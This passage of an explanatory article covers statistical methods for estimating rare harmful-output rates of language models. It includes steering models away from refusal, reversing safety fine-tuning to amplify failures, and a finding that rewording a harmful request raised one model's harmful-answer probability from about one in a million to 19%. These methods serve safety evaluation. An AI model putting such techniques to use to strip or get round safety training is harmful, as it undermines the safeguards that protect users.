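Testers with access to a model's internals can use importance sampling. They draw responses from a modified model that fails more often, then weight each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. The average weight, counting passes as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate.

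In the ideal case, sampling from the modified model takes far fewer samples than direct sampling. Suppose the only failing response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 2 under the modified one. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0002. Twenty samples from the modified model give an estimate of the original failure rate with a relative standard deviation of 22%. Direct sampling would need about 200,000 samples to match that precision.

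The gains are smaller in practice. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) weakened five safety-trained models by shifting their internal activations away from refusal. They report matching direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Each such estimate applies to one exact prompt. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, rewording raised the probability from about one in a million to 19%. A safety evaluation therefore needs a representative set of prompts, even if its estimate for each prompt is precise.

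#### ALE and its failures

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, October 2026) instead presents a method that reverses the effects of safety training. It measures how fine-tuning that makes a failure rarer changed the probability of each possible next token. It then shifts those probabilities back, past their values in the original model, until failures are common.

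The logarithm of the failure rate often changes along a nearly straight line as the push grows, before levelling off. ALE uses unlabelled samples to find a point on the straight part. Testers then label about 1,000 samples there. The share of failures gives the height of the line, and the token probabilities of the failing samples give its slope. Following the line back gives

estimated rate = amplified rate × e^(−slope × distance).

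In one test, the model had to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand direct samples typically contained no failures, while 1,024 samples at the chosen amplification contained 124.

Across 41 test cases, including some with rates of a few in 100,000, 37 of ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. But ALE assumes the trend it extrapolates is a straight line, and its estimates go wrong when the trend bends. One estimate was about an eighth of the measured rate, and another was five times too high.

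Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same samples. It worked well when the amplified model wrote the same kinds of faulty program as the original. In one case the amplified model wrote none of those kinds, and the estimate was 1.3% of the measured rate. The upper end of the 95% interval was only 2% of that rate, so the interval did not indicate the error. In another case the estimate was 11 times too high. Checking which failures were missing required the large direct sample that importance sampling is supposed to avoid.

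*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and explains that the missing failures can have extremely large weights when they appear. Like the raw proportion, the estimate is then unbiased but unhelpful, because it is usually too low and occasionally far too high.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, not a modified one. They use the model's internal activity to identify partly written responses that look likely to end in failure, and repeatedly shift sampling effort towards those.

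These methods provide new evidence about the system, which a prior cannot do, so they are the better choice for developers who can use them. Outside testers often can't, because Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights and ALE requires the token probabilities of both versions. The evidence for ALE comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code.

### What a report should state

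The same log can produce a raw proportion of 0%, a posterior mean of 2.4% and an upper limit of 14%. Readers need enough detail to recompute each figure and choose the one that suits their decision. The table shows what a report on a simple evaluation could contain.

| Item | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated quantity | Chance that one attempt at a prompt of this kind gets a harmful answer, as scored by a named judge | A rate per attempt differs from a rate per prompt or per ten attempts |
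| Failures and trials, k and n | 2 in 150 | They allow pooling and any other estimate |
| Stopping rule | 150 trials, fixed in advance | Bias and coverage depend on it |
| Grouping | 150 different prompts, one attempt each | Repeated attempts carry less information |
| Estimate and prior | Raw proportion 1.3%; posterior mean 1.7% with a Jeffreys prior on the failure rate | The prior can matter more than the data |
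| Interval and method | Exact one-sided 95% upper limit, 4.1% | A release threshold calls for a limit |

If attempts are grouped, Kaur recommends that testers report both the exact limit for the actual counts and a limit from a model of the grouping, such as the beta-binomial. Kaur advises against putting the effective number of trials into the exact formula, which is meant for whole numbers of independent trials. Kaur also recommends that testers report the relative costs and prior odds behind their threshold.

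Few developers publish this much. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None of the results came with the information about grouping needed to interpret them.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows why the choice of quantity to estimate matters. According to Kaur, the card reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.
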